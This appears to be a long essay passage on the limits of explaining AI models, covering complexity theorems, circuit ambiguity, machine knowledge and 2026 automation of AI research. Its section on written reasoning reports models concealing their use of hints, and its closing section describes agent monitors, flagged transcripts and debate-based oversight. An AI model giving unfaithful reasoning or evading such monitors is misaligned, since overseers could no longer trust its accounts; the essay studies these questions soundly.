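These results neither contradict nor confirm the complexity theorems. An attribution graph covers one prompt, matches the model only approximately and need not be the smallest possible, so drawing one is not among the problems that Adolfi and colleagues proved hard. The failures on three quarters of the prompts may have had ordinary causes, such as a poor replacement model or the lack of an account of attention. Reading the graphs takes people hours, but a machine that could interpret them reliably would remove that human limit.

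Research in 2026 has progressed in two directions that nobody seems to have combined yet. Hadad and colleagues provide guarantees, but only for small image networks. Gurnee and colleagues changed a large language model's answers by swapping directions in its J-space, but did not prove that a swap would work for every prompt.

### When several circuits fit

A searcher with unlimited time might still find several circuits that reproduce the same behaviour. In the toy network, 16 of the 64 possible sets of components give the right output for every input. Five of these cannot lose any part without failing: {v₁}, {v₂, v₄}, {v₂, v₅}, {v₃, v₄} and {v₃, v₅}. Each is a correct answer to the question of which components are enough.

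Considering more combinations of inputs can sometimes remove the ambiguity. Simas describes a vehicle controller with two hazard sensors. If the sensors always give the same reading, either one is enough, so there are two smallest sets of inputs that preserve the controller's decisions. If the readings can differ, the controller needs both. Simas proves that when every combination of inputs is possible, there is exactly one such smallest set. This is not always true of internal components, since the toy network's five circuits all match its output on all four possible inputs.

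The smallest circuit is {v₁}, but it gives a misleading account of how the network works, because removing v₂ alone from the whole network also changes the output. The effects of v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, as do those of v₄ and v₅, so neither pair has a visible effect.

Explanations of real networks can also conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention that Bilal Chughtai and colleagues and Dashiell Stander and colleagues both explained how small networks learn the same algorithmic task, combining two rearrangements of a few objects into one. Both explanations looked valid, but their mechanisms were inconsistent. Wilson Wu and colleagues later found structure that both groups had missed, and used it to prove that 45 per cent of the networks they had trained on one version of the task were at least 95 per cent accurate. They could not get any useful guarantee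 from the earlier explanations. So the conflict was at least partly due to incomplete knowledge, and further research reduced it.

For cases that evidence does not settle, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose criteria from the philosophy of science. One of them, which they take from David Deutsch, is that a good explanation should be hard to vary. They make this precise with the score

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

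where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if the explanation E is true, and k(E) is a measure of how complicated E is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it raises the score.

This penalises explanations with arbitrary additions, but it does not guarantee a single best explanation, because two very different explanations can each be better than all their neighbours. The result also depends on how one measures complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures: the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They accept that different measures may rank explanations differently.

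In the toy network, an omniscient knower would face the same choice. It would know all 16 sufficient sets and the effect of every removal, but no further fact would determine which circuit was the real one. The choice depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to copy the behaviour needs only v₁. One who wants to ensure that no remaining set of components can produce it has to remove at least three, either v₁, v₂ and v₃ or v₁, v₄ and v₅.

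## A complete explanation of a language model

A circuit accounts for one behaviour of a network. A complete explanation of a language model would let anyone who had it work out what the model would do with any prompt. In a sense the developers already have one, because a model's weights and the code that runs them determine how likely every output is. But a large model can have a trillion weights, and it is unclear whether a text short enough for a person to read could contain the same information.

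### Kolmogorov complexity

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring how complicated something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length, in bits, is its Kolmogorov complexity. For a function f that turns inputs into outputs,

K(f) = the length of the shortest program that outputs f(x) for every input x.

A text that repeats "01" a million times has two million characters but very low complexity, because one line of code can print it. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about two million bits. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

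Changing the programming language changes the value by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for another.

No algorithm can calculate the complexity of every string. If one could, a program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. The program would need only the algorithm and a few extra lines. If the program were shorter than a billion bits, it would describe the string in fewer bits than the shortest possible description, which is a contradiction. (If the program is longer than that, a larger number gives the same contradiction.) So people who have compressed a model usually can't tell whether a much shorter description exists, and a faster computer would not change this.

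### Agreement on every input

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation of a model f as another function, g, that approximates f, and counts g as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity, K(g), is below some threshold. His central result is that if g is simpler than f, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and f would be no more complex than g.

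This follows almost directly from the definition and holds for any reader of the explanation. But a single wrong output among trillions may not matter, so we should ask how large the error has to be.

Rao argues that even the average error, weighted by how often each input occurs, must be above zero. This is correct if every input sometimes occurs. For the case where some inputs never occur, he imagines a second model that agrees with f on the inputs that do occur and gives simple outputs for the rest. He reasons that describing this second model and then correcting the remaining outputs would describe f more briefly than its shortest description, which is a contradiction. This follows only if the corrections, and a rule for telling which inputs occur, take up almost no space, but the corrections can take up nearly all of the description.

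For example, suppose f takes inputs of 20 bits. If the first bit is 0, it outputs 0. For each of the other 524,288 inputs, its output is a coin toss recorded in a table. The complexity of f is then almost certainly about 524,288 bits. But if inputs that start with 1 never occur, the explanation "it always outputs 0" has an average error of zero.

Nearly all of the 10^50 possible ten-token prompts are gibberish that nobody will ever type, and an explanation of a language model might be much shorter if it ignored them. But it is hard to predict which prompts will occur, and people who want to misuse a model look for strange ones.

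Rao also overstates how inaccurate short explanations of random functions are. He considers a function whose output for each input is a coin toss, and claims that any description even slightly shorter than the full table is very likely to be wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. But a description that copies 60 per cent of the table and gives the more common outcome for the rest would be wrong about at most 20 per cent of the inputs. His proof works only for descriptions up to about 18 per cent as long as the table. Even for random functions, the error grows gradually as the explanation gets shorter.

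### Adding the model's performance

A bad model may be easy to explain. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, therefore include performance in their result. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that a model gives to the output y after the prompt x. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate these probabilities to any desired accuracy. Let C(y|x) be the conditional complexity of y, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. They prove that

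E[−log₂ Q(Y|X)] + E[ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c.

Here ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits, and E is the average over the prompts and correct outputs in the environment where the model works. The constant c, which is negative, does not depend on the model. The proof has three main steps:

1. A completely faithful explanation lets a computer calculate the probability of every output.
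2. The computer can then use a standard code that gives likely outputs short codewords. An output with probability 1/8, for instance, needs about 3 bits and at most 4 more for rounding.
3. The explanation, the codeword and a fixed decoder together make a program that outputs y. This program can't be shorter than the shortest one, so its length is at least C(y|x).

The logarithmic term accounts for the information needed to mark where the explanation ends. Suzuki and Wang call the result a quadrilemma, because a model that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both completely faithful and short. The result also applies to explanations of a model's internal workings, since one can count its internal values as part of the output.

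The first term, −log₂ Q(y|x), is the logarithm of the model's perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts text. Researchers usually adjust perplexity for the length of the text, but Suzuki and Wang define it as 1/Q(y|x) for the whole output. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 1/4, its usual perplexity is 4 for a text of any length, but the log-perplexity of a 1,000-token answer under Suzuki and Wang's definition is 2,000 bits. A model that is good by the usual measure can therefore have a large first term, which leaves less for the explanation to supply.

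Sometimes the inequality puts no limit on the explanation. Suppose the correct output is a new series of 1,000 coin tosses every time. Each series has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but the best possible model gives it a probability of 2^−1000, so the first term is also 1,000 bits. "All series are equally likely" is a complete explanation of this model.

Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the bound places no limit on explanations if the complexity of the outputs is no greater than their unavoidable randomness. In their contrasting example, the correct output is always the same long, patternless string. A model that predicts this string well must contain it, and so must any completely faithful explanation of the model. The bound therefore limits explanations only where a model has learned to predict something complex.

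### A directory of random codes

If a company gives each of its million employees a random six-digit code, specifying one code takes about 20 bits. Suppose a model that answers questions about these codes gives the correct code a probability of 1/2. Its log-perplexity is then 1 bit, so the explanation has to supply the other 19 bits. That is less than three characters of plain text at 7 bits each, and the constant c may well be larger than this.

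This weakness is general, because a program can always print an answer directly, so the complexity of an answer is never much greater than its length. The inequality, applied to one answer at a time, therefore does not imply that an explanation must be much longer than the answers, which people can read.

We can get a stronger bound by treating all million questions as one input and all million codes as one output. The codes then have a complexity of about 19.9 million bits, and the model's log-perplexity is one million bits. A completely faithful explanation therefore needs about 18.9 million bits, or 2.7 million characters. At 238 words a minute, the average reading speed that Suzuki and Wang use, this would take about 41 hours to read. With a billion codes, the explanation would take almost five years to read without a break.

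Language models resemble this directory to the extent that they store facts that do not follow from other facts, such as people's birthdays. Nobody can calculate how complex a model's environment is. Suzuki and Wang point out that computers wrote poor text until models became very large. This is some evidence that no short program can write good text, but it is not strong, because one may exist that nobody has found.

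An approximate explanation would be subject to the same limit if it still allowed a reader to predict most of the codes, because it would then describe a good model of the directory, and the inequality would apply to that model too. A different kind of explanation can be short: "The model looks up the employee in a stored list and gives the correct code half the time." Nobody could work out a code from this sentence, so it is far from completely faithful, but it tells a reader most of what they would want to know about how the model works.

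### Reading two terabytes

If the shortest exact description of a model has a billion bits, no knower can find a shorter one, because none exists. Suzuki and Wang add a limit for humans, who cannot understand an explanation that is too long. They support this with figures for reading speed and with the world record for memorising digits of π, which is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. A model with seven billion weights of 8 bits each has 56 billion bits, and they call a model of that size extremely small by 2026 standards.

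A trillion 16-bit weights take up two terabytes. At 25 bytes a second, a person would need about 2,500 years to read them. The shortest description of the model needs at most two terabytes and could be far shorter. Engineers often store weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 with little loss of performance, though this produces a slightly different model.

Two terabytes fit on one ordinary disk. An agent that could hold the whole program in mind would already have a completely faithful explanation, and neither theorem would stop the agent from using it. The theorems combine the length of a description with a human limit, which Rao also builds into his threshold for interpretability.

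### A short program for an opaque network

A network can also have a short exact description and still be opaque, so the length of a description is a poor guide to opacity. This follows from the definitions in the two papers, though neither makes the argument.

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so a program that reproduces its training would need only the rules of chess, the design of the network, the learning procedure and a random seed. The seed is the number from which the computer generates all its random choices. Such a program might be a few thousand lines long. If the computer always carries out the operations in the same order, the program always produces the same weights. So although the trained network has tens of millions of weights, its complexity is no greater than the length of this program.

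The program even counts as a completely faithful explanation, because a computer can run it to train the network and then calculate the probability of any move. But someone who read it would learn only how AlphaZero was trained, not why it sometimes pulls back its queen when most players would attack.

This is a problem for Rao, who treats every function below his complexity threshold as interpretable. It does not refute Suzuki and Wang, for whom a short explanation is necessary but not sufficient. But their inequality implies very little about chess, because a short program could find the best move in any position by searching every possible continuation. The search would take far longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time.

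In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that does, called logical depth. Roughly, the depth of an object is the time the fastest program takes to produce it, counting only programs almost as short as the shortest. Without this restriction, a program that simply stored the object would usually be the fastest.

| Object | Complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Low | Low, because a short program prints them quickly |
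| A million coin tosses | High | Low, because the shortest program just prints a stored list |
| The weights of a network trained by self-play | Low | Probably high, because the only known short program has to carry out the training |

AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess, simulating 800 continuations before each move. The short training program contains all the information about the finished network, but it is little help to a person, who would have to carry out trillions of steps to extract that information.

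Nobody has proved that AlphaZero's weights are deep, and another short program might produce them quickly. Ruling this out is difficult in a similar way to proving that Rule 30 has no shortcut. Depth also explains only part of the opacity. A mind fast enough to follow the whole training could still be like Beisbart's Susan, who knows every step of a simulation but may not understand why its result arises.

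A language model differs from AlphaZero because a program that reproduced the language model's training would also have to contain the training text, which is often much longer than the weights. Even the shortest description of such a model is probably long, and the model probably also has considerable depth. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on computing time to future work, but they note that current models use the same weights many times and so take more computation than their size suggests.

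### Explaining part of a model

Both papers recommend partial explanations, and one way to give one is to cover fewer inputs. Rao considers functions whose output changes only gradually as the input changes. Such a function can be described approximately by dividing the space of inputs into small cells and listing one output for each cell. If an input consists of 1,000 numbers and the range of each is divided into ten intervals, there are 10^1000 cells. But if the inputs that occur in practice lie close to a surface with only ten dimensions, about 10^10 cells may be enough. These figures are upper bounds, because some functions have much shorter descriptions, such as one that takes 1,000 numbers and returns the first.

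A local explanation covers only the inputs close to a given one. Rao claims that its length grows in proportion to the logarithm of the size of the region. This is right for a region so small that one output is accurate enough everywhere in it. For a larger region, his explanation is a program that finds the cell containing the input and returns the output stored for that cell, but he does not count the space needed to store all these outputs. If he were right, the same argument would give a short explanation of the function for all inputs, which would contradict his claim that explanations must grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

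It is also hard to define a small region of prompts. Adding the word "not" to a question can reverse the correct answer.

A more promising idea is to fix the purpose first and, as Rao proposes, specify which inputs matter for it, how much error is acceptable and what form the explanation may take. A search for the circuit behind one behaviour fits this description. An explanation can also cover every input if it describes only one property of the outputs, as with the network whose last step keeps every output between 0 and 1. The theorems do not rule out short explanations like this, because nobody can use such explanations to calculate the exact outputs.

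### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning looks like an explanation of the answer, and it is usually short enough to read. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached the answer. In one common test, they add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

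*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites two studies with very different results. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in 1 to 20 per cent of cases. In 2026 Young tested 12 models with between 7 and 685 billion weights and reported faithfulness of 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did.

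The second range is higher, but this does not show that written reasoning became more faithful within a year, because different models and tests can give different results. The results also depend on which classifier judges the reasoning, the subject of the 2026 paper *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*.

Other tests change the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the model gives the same answer after someone inserts a serious mistake, it probably did not rely on that step. According to *Lie to Me*, faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so no single score can describe a model's faithfulness in every setting.

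*Position* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change the factors identified as decisive in a model's reasoning and check whether the model then behaves as the reasoning implies. This test is demanding because it covers nearby cases as well as the original one. Researchers can also make a model unlearn the knowledge behind one reasoning step and see whether its answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares faithfulness to the written text with faithfulness to the knowledge stored in the weights, and finds the two related but asymmetric. It also warns that tests in which researchers know the true reasoning are tied to particular tasks, so their results may not apply to other tasks.

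The theorems about complete explanations do not account for these failures, because even a short text has room for a sentence mentioning a hint. Training seems to be part of the cause. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a study in which rewarding a model only for correct answers lowered its faithfulness by 10 to 14 points, while its accuracy stayed the same. Developers could also reward faithful reasoning, as *Position* suggests, so at least some of this opacity is not essential. But even perfectly faithful reasoning would explain only one answer, and it would probably leave out processing that the model cannot put into words.

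### What regulators can ask for

Rao concludes that no regulation can simultaneously achieve unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. Regulators can limit how complex models may be, accept some error, or accept that people will not understand the models. He recommends stricter limits on error for riskier uses, and different explanations for different readers, such as auditors and people affected by a decision.

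He also thinks that some rules may be impossible to follow, and mentions Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act. The article will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. That does not require an explanation that would let someone predict every output, so Rao's theorem does not make compliance impossible.

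Suzuki and Wang also want regulators to assume that explanations of AI will always be incomplete, and to focus on the model behaviour that matters for its use. "Always" is too strong, since a person can read all of a small decision tree. The advice is sensible for large language models, but it should not excuse a false explanation of a particular decision. If a bank says that its model refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low, an auditor can raise the income in the application and see whether the model's decision changes.

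## Science carried out by machines alone

In each case so far, the knower has been a person who relies on a machine. Humphreys thought that the theory of knowledge should also admit machines as knowers. His argument for such a post-anthropocentric epistemology, in his 2009 *Synthese* article, runs roughly as follows:

1. In more and more fields of science there are "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities", because computational methods go beyond what people can do.
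2. A theory of knowledge built around human abilities misdescribes these fields, since no human examines and justifies the results.
3. The theory should therefore admit knowers who are not human.

Nearly all earlier theories were about people. Humphreys points out that even Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions is about communities of human scientists. Karl Popper was an exception, arguing in 1972 that a book of logarithms contains knowledge even if a computer printed it and nobody ever reads it. Humphreys found this too abstract for his purposes, perhaps because it concerns the book's contents rather than the machine that computed them.

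The third step does not follow from the first two. A pocket calculator is a better authority on long division than any person, but only in that it is more often right. Someone can accept this and still hold, as computational reliabilism does, that only people know things, sometimes by means of instruments whose workings they cannot follow.

That reply works only if a person uses the result. In the hybrid scenario someone always does, and scientists have to design their representations to suit both the computer and its human readers. In the automated scenario, where machines do all the science, a philosopher can ignore human abilities. Humphreys found the automated scenario more interesting for this reason, although he expected the hybrid one to last for the near future. The automated scenario is also a better test of his conclusion, because if machines discovered a new particle and no person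 ever heard about it, either the machines would know about the particle or nobody would.

The essay *More-than-human science* presents fully automated science as one more step in a long trend. Human mathematicians, including Katherine Johnson, did calculations for the first American space flights, and less than a decade later computers did most of the calculations for the Moon missions. Those computers answered engineers' questions, but machines doing science alone would also choose the questions, and the essay suggests they might pick some that people have no reason to pursue.

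### Networks of machines

Humphreys discussed machine knowledge in *Network Epistemology* (2009), a short article that compares networks of computers with communities of people. Philosophers usually define knowledge as a kind of belief, and it is doubtful whether the computer that steers a telescope believes anything. A definition for machines could replace belief with something an engineer can look for. For example, a device might count as knowing something about a system if it stores an accurate model of the system, acquired the model by a reliable process, and uses it to produce its outputs. The device would not need to be conscious or have words for anything in the model.

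Humphreys drew examples from astronomy, particle physics and genomics, and in all three fields data can pass through several machines before a person sees them. NASA's Swift satellite looks for gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from exploding or colliding stars. When it detects one, it sends the burst's position to the ground within seconds, and robotic telescopes can turn towards it before any astronomer reads the message. At the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second. Electronics and software keep the data from only a few thousand of these crossings, so nobody can examine the others later. In genomics, one program joins short fragments of DNA into a genome, and another predicts what each gene does by comparing it with genes in a database.

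Scientists also rely on colleagues whose work they have not checked, but networks of computers differ from human communities. A computer can send another an exact copy of its model, which no teacher can do for a student. The two computers need a common data format but no human concepts. Agreement among computers may also be weaker evidence than agreement among scientists. If a thousand computers run the same faulty program on the same data, their identical answers are no better evidence than one.

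Errors can spread through such a network. In 2009 Alexandra Schnoes and colleagues checked the functions that databases listed for enzymes in 37 well-studied families. A database that experts curated by hand had an error rate close to zero for most families. In databases that relied more on software, the average error rate ranged from 5 to 63 per cent across the six larger groups that contain these families. A program that compares a new gene with a wrongly labelled one will probably copy the mistake, and the next program may then use both labels as evidence. A wrong entry is not knowledge on any definition, but a network of machines needs some way to identify such entries.

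### Does the machine know anything?

Some thermostats measure how quickly a house warms up and use this to decide when to switch on the heating. Such a thermostat has reliably acquired a fairly accurate model and uses it, yet few people would say that it knows anything about heat. A defender of machine knowledge can answer that the thermostat does know something, though very little, or can require that a knower be able to apply its model to new kinds of question.

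The philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge, which requires only a true belief that comes from a reliable ability, from reflective knowledge, which also requires some grasp of why the ability is reliable. A telescope's computer could have something like animal knowledge without reflective knowledge. Machines that did science alone would need some reflective knowledge too, since they would have to notice when an instrument had drifted or a method no longer applied. Whether to call this "knowledge" is partly a choice of words, but engineers can test whether a system can detect its own failures.

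Another objection is that a knower must be answerable for what it claims. Robert Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That's red" when it sees something red. The parrot cannot give a reason, and it does not grasp that whatever is red is coloured, so in Brandom's view it has not claimed anything. Unlike the parrot, language models can reply to challenges, although their replies may not describe how they reached the answer. But a model has no career to lose if it makes up data. A company can accept responsibility for the model's results, as OpenAI's staff did for ten mathematical proofs, but then people are still part of the process.

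Answerability seems to matter less where others can check the work. In 2011 an anonymous user of the website 4chan posted a proof about the shortest string that contains every ordering of n symbols. Mathematicians noticed it years later, confirmed it and wrote it up with "Anonymous 4chan Poster" as first author. Nobody was answerable for the original proof, but mathematicians still learned the theorem from it. In the automated scenario, machines would also have to do the checking. Newman's objection that people should not defer to a machine as a superior authority does not apply there, because no people are involved.

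### Science that people do not understand

Thagard objected that Humphreys' book undervalues explanation compared with prediction, because even physicists want to know why the planets go round the sun. The physicist Iulia Georgescu makes a similar point about AI in *Science Needs Scientists*, where she writes that discovery is not the same as understanding. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle-physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They think scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions.

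This is an objection to the automated scenario only if machines cannot understand anything. Krenn and Champion use a definition by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, which says that scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. Krenn and Champion think the definition applies to machines in principle, but they admit that the condition about exact calculation is hard to apply to an algorithm, presumably because an algorithm gets all its answers by calculating. If machines can meet some version of the definition, science without people could still include understanding, although people would not have it.

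Krenn was in this position himself when he, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used AI to design detectors for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes produce. The system found more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive than the ones hundreds of researchers had developed over decades. The team could follow the calculations that verified the designs, but after half a year of analysis they still did not understand why the designs worked.

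King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* calls results like this "alien science", and Hector Zenil, one of the researchers, thinks people may never catch up with it. Half a year is weak evidence for that. Krenn's group usually needed weeks to understand the quantum-optics experiments its programs designed. After the group wrote Theseus, a program that represents the experiments as graphs and removes whatever is unnecessary, it could often understand the solutions immediately. A better representation may also make the detectors easier to understand.

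People have to decide whether to trust a result even when they do not understand it. In *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation* (2019), Symons and Alvarado argue that trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory. In everyday life people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt, but Symons and Alvarado think science has stricter norms. Their requirements do not include understanding every step, so a result from automated science could meet them. An automated laboratory's past success in another field would not be enough on its own.

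People can sometimes supply the empirical evidence without following the research. The neuroscience magazine The Transmitter warns that thousands of AI agents working on one open dataset could produce p-hacking, or trying analyses until one looks significant, on an industrial scale. If 1,000 agents each test a different false hypothesis and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, about 50 will report a discovery. The magazine suggests keeping some of the data private for confirmation. If people test those 50 claims once on the private data, only two or three should pass by chance. This works only if the agents cannot access the private data or keep resubmitting claims until one passes.

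### How far AI research was automated in 2026

AI research is a good place to look for the automated scenario, because the companies that build the most capable models also use them to build the next ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both published measures of this use in September 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, to estimate how much of its research and development falls at each level from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). OpenAI also used Epoch's categories of research work, but only to sort what its agents do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research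 and development into over sixty tasks and calls the list a first attempt.

| Company | What it measured | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Running time of agents, in eight-hour days, for each day of human labour | 3.1 in mid-August |
| OpenAI | Successful tasks of 4 to 8 human hours in which a person intervened at least once | Over half in the last six months |
| Anthropic | Work at AL4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and a person supervises | 26 per cent in August |
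| Anthropic | Work at AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution alone | None |

These figures are not comparable. OpenAI's 3.1 is an amount of time, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Running time can also include a lot of idling. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input.

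Anthropic's index is closer to Humphreys' question, because it measures who leads the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share at AL4 was below 1 per cent in February and that Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic says it used its own models for the ratings, so people who want to know how much research machines lead have to either trust a machine's classification or check it by rating a random sample of the same work themselves.

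Both companies report that people still play an essential part. At OpenAI, people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a very small share of what the agents write. This is the hybrid scenario, with machines doing most of the routine work.

Tests of research ability support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models went from succeeding about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. Original research is harder, because nobody supplies the method or the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished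 papers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one paper with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases are very few, and researchers may judge other approaches to their own question harshly. Still, the agents failed at judging whether a result is any good, a part of research that OpenAI leaves to people.

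The best later evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main estimate is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the speed-up estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

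Anthropic employees who used the best internal model gave a much higher figure for their own work: they thought it made them about 12 times as productive. People often overestimate such gains, and the two figures cover different periods, but both could be right. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 52 per cent of their work and no faster at the rest, their work as a whole would go 1.9 times as fast. OpenAI expects this kind of bottleneck, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

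METR says that people remain in control and use AI mainly as an assistant, but that there are signs that fully autonomous contributions "will play a larger role soon". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarizes METR's view as saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

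Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, evidence about automated research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes further metrics, including the share of research spending that goes to capital and whether human oversight keeps up with the pace of research. The research is opaque to the public because of secrecy, not because of anybody's nature, and the companies could make it less opaque by publishing.

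### When one machine explains another

In August, Anthropic ran about 30,000 agents at any one time on its main internal platform. An automatic monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which people saw about 50.

If one of these monitoring systems came to understand the agents completely, the agents would be transparent to that system but just as opaque to people as before, because opacity is relative to a knower. People would gain an explanation only if a person or machine could translate the system's account into terms they can use.

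OpenAI tried a small version of this in 2023. Its researchers had GPT-4 write a short English description of what activates each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. To score a description, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activity on other texts, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real activity. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and most scored poorly. When Jing Huang and colleagues tested the most confident descriptions more strictly, they found that the neurons often responded to texts that did not fit the description or failed to respond to texts that did. Changing a neuron's activity also had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept that the neuron supposedly represented.

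A translation can leave out much of the full account, but it has to preserve what its readers need for their purpose. To predict the system, they need a translation that gives the same predictions as the full account for the inputs they care about. To correct the system, they also need it to be right about what would happen after a change. For the network that recognises cancer from a hospital's printed mark, "it responds to the texture of the tissue" and "it responds to the mark" might predict the same answers for every scan the hospital has, but only the second correctly predicts what happens if someone covers the mark. The translation should also state where it stops being reliable, because a simplified account without its exceptions can mislead people more than no account.

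People can check a translation by using it to make predictions. An independent team could choose new inputs and new changes to the system after the explaining machine has finished, so that the machine cannot fit its translation to the test. One group would predict the results with the translation and another without it. If the first group did no better, they would have learned nothing useful about those cases from the translation, however clear it seemed. If they did much better, people would have good reason to trust the translation for similar cases, though not for very different ones.

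People can settle a dispute over a calculation by checking only a small part of it. Suppose two machines give different results for a simulation of 10^13 steps. A referee asks both for the state of the calculation halfway through. If the states match, the disagreement began in the second half, and if they differ, it began in the first. Halving the interval about 43 times leads to a single step, which a person can check by hand. Computer scientists have used this idea to let a weak computer supervise strong ones, and in 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed something similar for AI, in which two systems debate a question in front of a human judge.

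The method shows which machine made a mistake at that step, and it establishes the final result if one of the two machines is right throughout. It fails if both make the same error, which is a real danger when they are copies of the same program. It also does not explain the result, since the person knows only one step out of 10^13. A dispute about what a neuron represents may have no single step that a person could check.

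Krenn and Champion want a "Teacher AI" that would answer questions, draw diagrams, invent simpler examples and set exercises, though they have not seen anyone make a practical effort to build one. They doubt that looking inside an AI is the best way to learn from it, since people learn from one another by talking rather than by inspecting brains. A fluent teacher could, however, give its students a simple and satisfying story that is false. Students who understood the design of one of the gravitational-wave detectors could say which mirror one might move or remove without losing sensitivity, and a simulator that the teacher does not control could test their answer. If teaching never got people that far, they could still build the detector and measure how well it works.
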